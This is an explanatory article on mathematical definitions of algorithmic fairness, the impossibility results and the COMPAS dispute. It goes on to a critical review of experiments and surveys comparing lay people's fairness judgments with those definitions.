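# Mathematical definitions of fairness and lay people's judgments of fairness

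## What do the mathematical definitions of fairness require, and why do they conflict?

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to sort people, for instance into applicants who will probably repay a loan and those who probably will not. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such sorting treats different groups of people justly. Much of this research defines fairness with formulas, so that anyone with the data can check whether a model meets them. One formula requires a lender to approve men and women at the same rate. Another requires equal approval rates only among the men and women who would repay. Researchers have proposed dozens of such conditions, and many of them cannot be satisfied at the same time. A smaller body of research asks lay people, meaning people without professional training in machine learning or fairness research, what they consider fair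 and compares their judgments with the formulas.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a mathematical paper on fairness criteria, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test can satisfy them all. Computer scientists and statisticians reached similar results in 2016 and 2017, during a public dispute over a risk score for criminal defendants.

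### The confusion matrix

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A and B are protected groups, which means that they are defined by a trait such as race or gender and that people compare outcomes between them to check whether the employer is fair. In group A, 60 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property the decision maker wants to predict, so it is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. In other settings, the property might be repaying a loan or committing another crime.

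The employer selects or rejects each applicant, and each applicant is either qualified or unqualified, which gives four combinations. The confusion matrix is a table that shows how many applicants fall into each.

| | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Not qualified | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Three ratios from this table come up often. The true positive rate, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of qualified people the employer selects. The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of unqualified people the employer selects. The positive predictive value, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of selected people who are qualified.

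### Definitions that compare groups

*Demographic parity* requires that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate. In symbols, (TP + FP)/N must be equal across groups, where N is the size of the group. If the employer selects 45 of the 100 applicants in A, it must also select 45 of the 100 in B. The definition ignores the labels, which here mark each applicant as qualified or not. That is the usual complaint about it, but it can also be a reason to want it. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), a survey in four countries, points out that unconscious bias often influences the labels. When it does, a rule that ignores them can help keep old bias from recurring.

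*Equal opportunity* requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in each group, so TP/(TP + FN) must be equal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the definition and illustrates it with lending, where people who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one, whatever their group. The definition places no condition on people who would default. *Equalized odds*, from the same paper, also requires the false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), to be equal, so that unqualified people have the same chance of selection in each group.

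*Error parity* requires the proportion of decisions that are wrong, (FP + FN)/N, to be the same in each group. Turning away a qualified person counts the same as hiring an unqualified one.

*Predictive parity* requires that the share of positive predictions that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), be the same in each group. In hiring, for example, a manager should have the same grounds for confidence in a new hire whichever group that person comes from.

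Now suppose the employer has perfect judgment and selects exactly the qualified applicants, 60 from A and 30 from B. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, the false positive rate is 0%, nobody receives a wrong decision, and every hire is qualified. Four of the five definitions therefore hold, but demographic parity fails because the employer selects 60% of A and 30% of B. Hardt and colleagues consider this a strong objection to demographic parity, since in their view a perfectly accurate predictor can hardly be discriminatory. Someone who suspects that the label "qualified" is itself the product of discrimination will find the objection less convincing.

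Suppose the employer restores parity by selecting 45 people from each group, qualified applicants first. In A it hires 45 of the 60 qualified people, a true positive rate of 75%, and no unqualified ones. In B it hires all 30 qualified people, a true positive rate of 100%, and 15 of the 70 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of about 21%. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail. Predictive parity also fails, because everyone hired from A is qualified but only two in three of those hired from B are. Error parity holds because the employer makes 15 mistakes in each group, even though every mistake in A is rejecting a qualified person and every mistake in B is hiring an unqualified one. It is therefore risky to rely on error parity alone.

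Demographic parity also doesn't require the employer to take qualified applicants first. It could choose 45 people from A carefully and 45 from B at random, and the selection rates would still match. On average, 13 or 14 of the people chosen from B would be qualified. Hardt and colleagues note that something like this can happen without malice when a model has little or no training data on one group.

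### Why they cannot all hold

When base rates differ between groups, as they do in the employer example, no selection rule can satisfy all the fairness definitions unless it predicts perfectly. Chouldechova (2017) showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using an identity that takes only a few lines to derive.

Let p be the base rate, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. A group of N people contains pN qualified people, so TP = TPR × pN. It contains (1 − p)N unqualified people, so FP = FPR × (1 − p)N. The predictive value settles how many false positives come with each true positive: FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. At a predictive value of 0.8, that is one unqualified hire for every four qualified ones. Put the first two expressions into the third and rearrange:

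FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors on the right are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 for A and B in the hiring example. In A, the employer hires 48 of the 60 qualified people and 12 of the 40 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 0.30. In B, it hires 24 of the 30 qualified people and 6 of the 70 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of about 0.09. An unqualified applicant from A is more than three times as likely to be hired as one from B, and no adjustment can remove this difference while PPV and TPR stay at 0.8 for both.

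| Group A / group B | Perfect selection | 45 from each group | TPR and PPV both 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 60% / 30% | 45% / 45% | 60% / 30% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 75% / 100% | 80% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 21% | 30% / 9% |
| Share of wrong decisions | 0% / 0% | 15% / 15% | 24% / 12% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% / 100% | 100% / 67% | 80% / 80% |

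An exception arises when PPV is 1 in both groups, because the middle factor is then zero and so are both false positive rates. For example, an employer who hires 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds. But few real predictors avoid false positives entirely.

The employer can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if qualified applicants have no better chance of selection than unqualified ones, as in a lottery among all 200 applicants. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f. Since 60% of A and 30% of B are qualified, the employer selects a share 0.6t + 0.4f of A and 0.3t + 0.7f of B. Demographic parity requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if t = f.

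In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores, where a model estimates each person's probability of being qualified and someone else makes the decision. They considered three conditions. *Calibration within groups* means that scores match the actual rates in each group, so 70% of the people in A with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise in B. *Balance for the positive class* means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups. *Balance for the negative class* is the same condition for unqualified people. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

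The proof fits the hiring example nicely. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, 60 in A and 30 in B. Let x be the average score of an unqualified person and y that of a qualified one. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Then

40x + 60y = 60

70x + 30y = 30

and the only solution is x = 0, y = 1. Every unqualified person has a score of 0 and every qualified person a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. Had the base rates been equal, the two equations would have coincided and other solutions would have existed. The dullest is to give everybody the base rate as a score.

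The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a panel of human interviewers faces the same constraint as a computer program.

The conflict is proved for yes-or-no outcomes, fixed behavior and exact equality, and many decisions about people are close enough to that setting for it to matter. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but it constrains predictors only as the tolerance shrinks toward zero. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites empirical work from 2023 in which allowing small violations made several criteria roughly compatible, more so for better models. It also gives a counterexample for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as income, where an imperfect predictor can be calibrated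 and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that behavior is fixed and constructs cases in which people respond to the decision rule and equal error rates coexist with predictive parity.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public through the case of COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, where judges used them to help decide whom to release before trial, and matched the scores with later criminal records. Here "positive" means "higher risk", so a false positive harms the person, whereas in the hiring example it benefited the applicant.

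ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had a medium or high risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's counts roughly support the company's claim, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend.

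The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* explain that both claims were correct on the same data but were about different things. The base rates in ProPublica's counts were 51.4% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4% for white defendants (966 of 2,454). If COMPAS were redesigned to have a predictive value of 0.60 and a true positive rate of 0.65 in both groups, then by Chouldechova's identity its false positive rates would be about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, and most of the gap that ProPublica reported would remain. Moving the cutoff for "higher risk", which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low, would not have solved the problem either, because Chouldechova found a large imbalance at a stricter cutoff too.

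The base rates may themselves be distorted. ProPublica, following Northpointe's practitioners' guide, counted a new arrest as reoffending, but arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant. ProPublica mentions a 2013 study of another risk score in which researchers suspected that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism. If the same is true here, every quantity calculated from this measure, including the false positive rate, is distorted too.

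### Individual fairness

Group rates can match while particular people fare badly, as the names out of a hat showed. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare pairs of people instead. Their definition, *individual fairness*, requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions. It takes the form of a limit on how far decisions may differ:

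D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of x's probabilities of each outcome, since the decision may involve a lottery. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences across all outcomes. On the right, d is the *similarity metric*, which gives the distance between two people for a given decision, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common.

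The employer in the earlier example, who selects 45 people from each group, could draw the 45 from A by lot from the 60 who are qualified. A qualified applicant from A would then have a 0.75 chance of selection, while a qualified applicant from B would be certain to be selected, so D = ½(|0.75 − 1.00| + |0.25 − 0.00|) = 0.25. If the distance between these two applicants under the metric is 0.1, the selection violates individual fairness, and the employer must bring their chances to within 10 percentage points of each other.

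The same lottery would pass if the distance were 0.3. The result therefore depends on d, which the definition does not specify. Dwork and colleagues assume that a metric exists and suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil rights organization could propose one. They say the public should be able to see and dispute it. They call justifying access to such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Later researchers have tried to learn the metric from human judgments. Dwork and colleagues also proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups, taken as wholes, are close together under the metric.

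### Where lay judgments can part from the formulas

The mathematics doesn't determine which definition an employer or a court should adopt. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The judgments of people outside the field could therefore inform the choice, but a mismatch between those judgments and a formula can arise in three ways.

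A lay person who is told that selecting 45 people from each group satisfies demographic parity may still call the selection unfair because she prefers another definition. If she objects that qualified people in A have a 75% chance of being selected and qualified people in B a 100% chance, she is applying equal opportunity, and the employer could meet her objection by switching to that definition. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) looked for this kind of mismatch between lay judgments and a definition in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, the first experiment to match lay people to group definitions.

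Or she may have misunderstood the definition. She might think demographic parity promises equal numbers of qualified hires, notice that the numbers are 45 and 30, and conclude that the employer broke its own rule. Her answer would then reflect the explanation she received much more than the formula. Such misunderstandings are common. Sasaki and colleagues explained four group definitions to 4,000 people, quizzed them on each, and counted only 1,532 as having understood correctly.

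A lay person may also hold a standard that none of the definitions contains. She may want somebody to answer for the decision, or think it wrong to judge an applicant by statistics about other people. No ratio in a confusion matrix measures either. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 people about models for granting bail. For most of the pairs of models tested, participants tended to prefer a human judge to either model, often even when they thought a model unbiased. They cited the judge's accountability and ability to treat each case individually. Some specialists have related doubts. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people. The main result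 of *The Pokémon Theorem* is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because the groups may still differ in ways that the criteria do not measure. Adding more definitions would therefore not guarantee that one of them matched her standard.

An experimenter who lets her choose only between formulas will record a preference in all three cases.

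## Which definition do people's choices between two algorithms match?

Srivastava and colleagues showed each participant a series of paired algorithms, asked which one in each pair was more discriminatory, and inferred from the answers which definition of fairness the person seemed to be applying. Most people's answers matched demographic parity. This differed from the researchers' two preregistered predictions, that most people would care about equal false positive or false negative rates when an algorithm predicts crime, and about equal accuracy when it predicts disease.

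Findings like these have influenced later research. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), for example, measures fairness by demographic parity, citing evidence that lay people understand it better than other measures and that it is closer to their own view of fairness. But Sasaki and colleagues mention two experiments in which people favored equalized odds, and in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) participants favored equal accuracy unless they knew that the groups' performance differed. Because these results conflict, it matters how Srivastava and colleagues inferred a definition from twenty choices.

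### One test

Every test showed the same ten people, whom Dasch, Rice and colleagues list in *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness* as three white men, two white women, two Black men and three Black women. Participants saw each person's true label, such as whether the person reoffended, and the labels that two hypothetical algorithms had predicted. Colors marked race and gender, and participants learned nothing else about the ten. The two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy, so participants could not choose just by picking the one with more mistakes. After each choice, they typed a reason and moved on to the next test, completing up to 20.

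The study used two scenarios, each with 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. In one, judges use predictions of future crime when they set bail or sentences. In the other, doctors use predictions of skin cancer to plan treatment. The instructions described the harm from both kinds of error: a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend may spend longer in jail, and one wrongly predicted not to reoffend may commit a crime that the court could have prevented.

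Here is an invented test of the same form. Two of the five Black defendants and two of the five white defendants reoffended.

- Algorithm 1 flags both Black reoffenders, one Black defendant who did not reoffend, and one of the two white reoffenders.
- Algorithm 2 flags both white reoffenders, one of the two Black reoffenders, and one Black defendant who did not reoffend.

Each algorithm makes two mistakes in ten. Someone who looks at how many people of each race an algorithm flags will object to Algorithm 1, which flags three Black defendants and one white defendant. Someone who looks at the mistakes will object to Algorithm 2, because both of its mistakes are about Black defendants.

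### From answers to a definition

Srivastava and colleagues considered four definitions: demographic parity, error parity, false discovery parity and false negative parity. The false discovery rate is one minus the positive predictive value, so false discovery parity is the same as predictive parity. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so false negative parity requires equal true positive rates.

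The first step is to compute, for each group, the rate that each definition requires to be equal across groups. Srivastava and colleagues call this rate the group's "benefit", although in the crime scenario it counts people whom the algorithm flags or misclassifies. Under demographic parity, Algorithm 1 has benefits of 0.6 for Black and 0.2 for white defendants, and Algorithm 2 has 0.4 for both.

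The next step turns the benefits into one number for how unequal they are. For this the researchers used the generalized entropy index, which *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) had adapted from the economics of inequality:

E = 1/(2N) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

Here N is the number of groups, b is a group's benefit, μ is the average benefit, and the sum runs over the groups. For Algorithm 1, μ is 0.4, so the ratios b/μ are 1.5 and 0.5, and their squares are 2.25 and 0.25. Subtracting 1 from each square gives 1.25 and −0.75, which add up to 0.5, and dividing by 2N = 4 gives an index of 0.125. For Algorithm 2, both ratios are 1, so the index is 0.

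People don't apply a standard perfectly, so the model of their answers has to allow for slips. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that a person who follows a given definition calls Algorithm 1 more discriminatory with probability

P = e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two algorithms' indices under that definition. This function is called the softmax. With indices of 0.125 and 0 it gives 1.133/(1.133 + 1), or about 0.53. The model thus expects a follower of demographic parity to object to Algorithm 1 only slightly more often than a coin would, even though it flags three times as many Black defendants as white ones.

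The last step is Bayes' rule. Each definition starts with a probability of 25%. After an answer, the program multiplies each definition's probability by the chance of that answer under the definition, then rescales the four results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the participant says that Algorithm 1 is more discriminatory:

| Definition | Black / white rate, Algorithm 1 | Index | Black / white rate, Algorithm 2 | Index | Chance of choosing Algorithm 1 | Probability afterwards |
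|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60% / 20% | 0.125 | 40% / 40% | 0 | 0.53 | 27.8% |
| Error parity | 20% / 20% | 0 | 40% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.38 | 19.8% |
| False discovery parity | 33% / 0% | 0.5 | 50% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 26.2% |
| False negative parity | 0% / 50% | 0.5 | 50% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 26.2% |

For demographic parity, the calculation is 0.531/(0.531 + 0.378 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.278, so one answer raises its probability only slightly from 0.25. Twenty answers to similar tests, all favoring demographic parity, would raise it to only about 63%. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched when the probability of one definition passed 80%.

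### Choosing the next question

The experiment used more informative tests than this one, chosen from a pool of 9,262. After each answer, the program scored the remaining tests and presented the highest-scoring one. The score is the expected increase in the sum of the squared probabilities of the four definitions. That sum is 0.25 when all four are equally likely and 1 when one is certain, so a test scores high if its answer is expected to concentrate the probability on fewer definitions. The invented test above scores 0.0035 at the start of a session. A test scores zero if every definition gives the same chance of choosing Algorithm 1, because the answer cannot help distinguish between them.

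High scores come from pairs of algorithms that differ sharply. If the ten people are split into four groups by race and gender, an algorithm that flags only Black women has an index of 1.5 under demographic parity, while one that flags a single person in each group has an index of 0.02. Given this pair, a follower of demographic parity would object to the first algorithm with probability 0.81. A few answers about pairs like this can outweigh dozens about pairs that differ only slightly.

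The selection rule comes from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). They had used it to identify which of four economic theories best described how each of 11 people chose between gambles, asking each person 30 questions. Their full algorithm, EC², draws a line between every two possible patterns of answers that point to different conclusions. It then picks questions that cut as many lines as possible, giving more weight to likelier patterns. The score above belongs to a faster approximation, the version Srivastava and colleagues ran.

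In simulations by Srivastava and colleagues, adaptive tests took about 20 answers to identify the definition a simulated participant was following, while random tests took at least 600. Each simulated participant followed one of the four definitions and answered according to the softmax model, as the method assumes. The simulations therefore show that the method is fast when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of people.

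### What the participants chose

| Definition matched with a probability above 80% | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% |
| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

Both registered predictions were wrong. False negative parity matched the choices of 4% of participants in the crime scenario, and error parity matched those of 3% in the medical one. The result is more credible because it went against what the researchers expected.

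Participants' typed explanations often fit the definitions they were matched to. One participant matched to demographic parity objected that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend," without mentioning whether the predictions were correct. Another, whom the program could not match to a definition, cited false negatives in one test and accuracy within groups in another. Dasch and colleagues caution that such explanations offer clues to people's reasons but cannot establish what caused their choices.

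To check whether careless clicking could have produced the result, Srivastava and colleagues simulated participants who answered at random and found that demographic parity did not have a high chance of ranking first. They also admitted only workers with a 99% approval rate on earlier tasks.

Participants may also have relied on demographic parity because it is the easiest of the four definitions to see. To test this, the researchers gave 20 participants a version with two menus. One let them choose whether the discrimination was by race, gender or both, and the other listed the computed disparities under each definition. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 participants in the crime scenario and 9 of the 20 in the skin cancer scenario.

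Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a majority in both cases, but the skin cancer result, 9 of 20, is 45%. The fall from 73 in 100 to 9 in 20 is also larger than chance would usually produce. The crime finding held when the interface changed but the skin cancer finding may not have, although 20 people are too few to be sure of either.

Finally, the researchers removed demographic parity from the list, added parity of false positive rates and of false omission rates (the share of people predicted negative who are actually positive), and ran the menu version with 50 participants per scenario. About half of the participants now matched none of the definitions. In the crime scenario, 32% matched false positive parity and 18% matched false negative parity. In the skin cancer scenario, 28% matched error parity, 18% false positive parity and 2% false discovery parity. Srivastava and colleagues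 take the large unmatched share as support for their main result, because the program had trouble finding another definition that fit once demographic parity was removed.

### Accuracy against equality

In the main experiment, the two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so the experiment could not measure how much accuracy people would give up for equality. A separate survey examined this using three algorithms.

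| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Algorithm B | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Algorithm C | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants chose the algorithm they considered morally most desirable to deploy. As the researchers had predicted, they gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high. In medicine, the high-stakes scenario was about skin cancer, where a missed diagnosis can shorten a life, and the low-stakes one was about flu symptoms that last two weeks at most. In criminal justice, the high-stakes scenario was about prison sentences of at least a year, and the low-stakes one was about $2,000 in bail.

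The table makes equality look rather unattractive, because Algorithm C is less accurate than Algorithm A for both women and men. Anyone who picks C accepts more mistakes for everybody to close the gap. Someone who cares a lot about equality may well refuse to do that when the mistakes are missed cancers. The choice between A and B is a fairer test, because B is 7 percentage points less accurate than A for men and 1 point more accurate for women. The survey also doesn't test demographic parity, because it offered equality of accuracy, which people in the main experiment hardly ever seemed to apply.

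### What if the right definition is not on the list?

The four probabilities always add up to 100%, so each one measures how well a definition fits compared with the other three, not whether it fits well. A participant whose standard of fairness is missing from the list can still end the session with 90% on demographic parity. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge assuming that, at least in their stylized setting, one or more of the definitions represents human judgment well.

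When such an assumption is false, the updating settles on whichever option comes closest to the process that produced the data, and collecting more data generally does not fix this, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026). The result can still look very certain. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich, Ding and colleagues re-examined a comparison of nine economic models in which one model had a probability of 99%. When they resampled the data, some model exceeded 99% in 35% of the samples, but five different models did so across those samples. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) reports similar behavior in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where the method assigns high confidence to one model when all the candidates are about equally wrong.

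The rerun without demographic parity suggests that something like this can happen with fairness judgments too. With the same menus, 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario had matched demographic parity, so about 15% might have been applying something else. When demographic parity was removed, the program confidently matched 50% to other definitions. If the 15% figure is right, about a third of the participants in the rerun were confidently matched to a definition they did not hold. The samples are small, the people were different, and the new menus may have changed how they thought about the question. Still, it is only partly reassuring that the other half matched no definition.

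Adaptive questions can make matters worse. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that choosing questions adaptively can bias the estimates when the true model is not among the candidates, and that the bias grows with the error in the candidates. For example, a participant might object to whichever algorithm flags more Black defendants and ignore the white ones. In most tests she will look like a follower of demographic parity. The program could distinguish her from one by comparing an algorithm that flags four Black and four white defendants with another that flags two Black defendants and no white ones. She would object to the first, and a follower of demographic parity would object to the second. But the program chooses questions to separate the four listed definitions,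 so it may never ask this one.

The omission of false positive parity from the main list is a particular problem, because ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned false positive rates and the researchers' own prediction for the crime scenario mentioned them. This definition appeared only in the rerun, where it was the most common match for crime. An algorithm that wrongly flags more Black defendants will often flag more of them in total, so a participant in the main experiment who agreed with ProPublica could easily have been counted as matching demographic parity.

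Demographic parity is also the only one of the four definitions that does not use the true labels. Anyone who ignored those labels would tend to make choices that match it, whether out of conviction or because the arithmetic was too hard. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) points out that even college-level lay people cannot reliably compute group percentages in their heads. The simulation with random answers does not address this possibility, since a person who looks only at the predictions is answering systematically. The menus do address it, but their evidence is mixed. Computed disparities made little difference for crime and apparently a large one for skin cancer.

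### How much depends on the response model?

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could have modeled the answers in many other ways and call their model one reasonable choice. It has some odd consequences. For example, Algorithm 1 in the invented test flags 60% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, which gives an index of 0.125. Counting the people it does not flag, 40% and 80%, lowers the index to about 0.056, although the predictions are the same.

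The effect is larger for error parity. Algorithm 2 has error rates of 40% and 0%, which give an index of 0.5, but its accuracy rates of 60% and 100% give an index of only 0.03. A follower of error parity objects to Algorithm 1 with probability 0.38 if the index uses error rates. With accuracy rates the probability is 0.49, so the participant's answer is barely evidence against error parity. The definition doesn't determine which rate to use, because equal error rates and equal accuracy are the same condition. The main experiment used error rates for three of its four candidates. When errors are rare, a single extra mistake can then make the index very high, and the model predicts that followers of those definitions will react strongly to it. If people aren't bothered by one mistake in five, the program will count their indifference as evidence against error parity even when they care about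 errors.

Swapping the two groups also leaves the index unchanged. An algorithm that flags 60% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants has the same index as Algorithm 1, so the model cannot represent a person who minds one algorithm more than the other.

The model cautiously assumes that answers are very noisy, so the program needs a lot of consistent evidence before it matches a participant to a definition. Sloman and colleagues found that models that assume more noise are less biased by adaptive questions. Because the raw answers are public, anyone could rerun the matching with accuracy rates or a different amount of noise and see how much of the 80% remains. A simpler check would be to count how often each matched participant chose the algorithm that is less fair by her supposed definition.

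### "Discriminatory" and "unfair"

The participants judged which algorithm was more *discriminatory*, and Srivastava and colleagues treated the answers as perceptions of fairness, but the two judgments can differ. If an employer hires all the qualified applicants and no others, somebody might call the outcome discriminatory because the groups fare so differently, yet think it fair because every qualified person got a job. One participant noticed this difficulty and asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

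The word "discriminatory" may also steer people, since it directs attention to how groups fare and the only personal details on display were race and gender. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) kept the word out of their descriptions of algorithms to avoid biasing the answers. The accuracy survey also avoided it and asked what was morally desirable to deploy. The main experiment did not ask that question about the paired algorithms, though it would have been a useful comparison. The safest reading of the 80% is that most of these participants saw unequal rates of prediction as the sign of a discriminatory algorithm when accuracy was equal.

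### Who took part

The participants were 74% liberal and 19% conservative, compared with 33% and 29% in the population figures that Srivastava and colleagues cite. Two thirds were between 25 and 40 years old. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups. In the crime scenario, the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives matched demographic parity. But if 19% of that scenario's 100 participants were conservative, the figure for conservatives is based on only about 19 people, and the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten.

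Liberals and conservatives may prefer different definitions. In two experiments with a total of 1,193 people, Lima and colleagues compared algorithms that ignore group membership with algorithms that favor historically marginalized or historically privileged groups. Both liberals and conservatives approved of the neutral algorithm and condemned the one that favors privileged groups. In hiring, they disagreed about the one that favors marginalized groups. Liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favors privileged groups. Demographic parity can require similar favoritism when base rates differ, as in the example of the employer who selected 45 people from each group. Srivastava and colleagues' participants compared predictions that had already been made and had no personal stake in them, so they could object to unequal rates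 without deciding who should lose a place to make the rates equal.

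## What do people prefer when equal outcomes conflict with equal error rates?

In their main experiment, Srivastava and colleagues inferred participants' preferred definition from their choices about ten people at a time, and did not include equal false positive rates among the candidates. Other researchers have asked people about the conflict directly, by showing them the group rates or describing the definitions in words. Demographic parity gets much less support in these studies, although no other definition is clearly preferred.

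### Two flawed bail models

Harrison and colleagues told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide which defendants should get bail. Each participant saw two models. The first treated Black and white defendants equally on one of four properties and unequally on another, and the second did the reverse.

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of correct predictions | 79% / 53% | 61% |
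| Outcomes: chance of getting bail | 65% / 41% | 53% |
| False positives: defendants mistakenly denied bail | 45% / 24% | 35% |
| Race | The model uses it | The model does not use it |

Equal accuracy means error parity, and equal outcomes means demographic parity. Some of the rates come from ProPublica's COMPAS data, and the rest are hypothetical.

The four properties form six pairs. For each pair, some participants saw models whose gaps all disadvantaged white defendants, and others saw models whose gaps all disadvantaged Black defendants, so the survey had twelve versions with about 40 people in each. In one version, the first model mistakenly denies bail to 35% of each group but grants bail to 65% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The second model grants bail to 53% of each group but mistakenly denies it to 45% of white defendants and 24% of Black defendants. Participants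 saw these rates as bar charts labeled with percentages. They rated each model, compared the two, and then said which one they would prefer to see in use.

Only three of the twelve versions produced a statistically significant preference.

| Equal false positive rates against | Group on the losing side | Prefer equal false positive rates | Prefer the alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White | 53.7% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
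| Equal accuracy | Black | 56.8% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Equal outcomes | White | 47.4% | 15.8% | 36.8% |

Harrison and colleagues call the preference for equal false positive rates over equal accuracy significant but not overwhelming. Yet among participants who preferred one model, at least three in four favored equal false positive rates in all three versions. In the other nine versions, at least 24.4% of participants leaned toward each model, so either choice would have disappointed a sizable group.

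Participants may have preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy simply because that model made fewer mistakes overall. If the two groups are the same size, the model with equal false positive rates is right 66% of the time (the average of 79% and 53%), and the model with equal accuracy is right 61% of the time. Their average false positive rates are almost identical. The comparison between equal false positive rates and equal outcomes doesn't have this problem, because both models grant bail to 53% of defendants on average and make about the same share of false positives.

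In that comparison, the preference for equal false positive rates was significant when white defendants were disadvantaged and disappeared when Black defendants were. But Harrison and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested the two versions of each pair against each other, so the result does not show that people apply a different standard depending on which group is disadvantaged. With about 40 people per version, they could easily have missed a difference. Only ten of the 502 participants justified their choice by mentioning which group was at a disadvantage.

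### Unbiased but not fair

Participants also rated each model for bias and for fairness, and the two ratings often differed. Of the 24 models (two in each of twelve versions), participants leaned toward calling 16 unbiased and one biased, but only one fair and six unfair.

One model satisfies demographic parity by granting bail to Black and white defendants at the same rate, but it mistakenly denies bail to more Black defendants. 68.9% of participants called it mostly or completely biased. Another model doesn't use race and grants bail to more Black defendants than white ones. 80.6% of the participants who saw it called it mostly or completely fair. When the same gap favored white defendants, 51.2% called the model mostly or completely fair.

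39% of participants rated at least one model as unbiased but not fair. The wording of the scales inflates this figure somewhat. The researchers counted "somewhat biased" as leaning toward unbiased and "somewhat fair" as leaning toward unfair, so the 39% includes participants who gave both answers about the same model.

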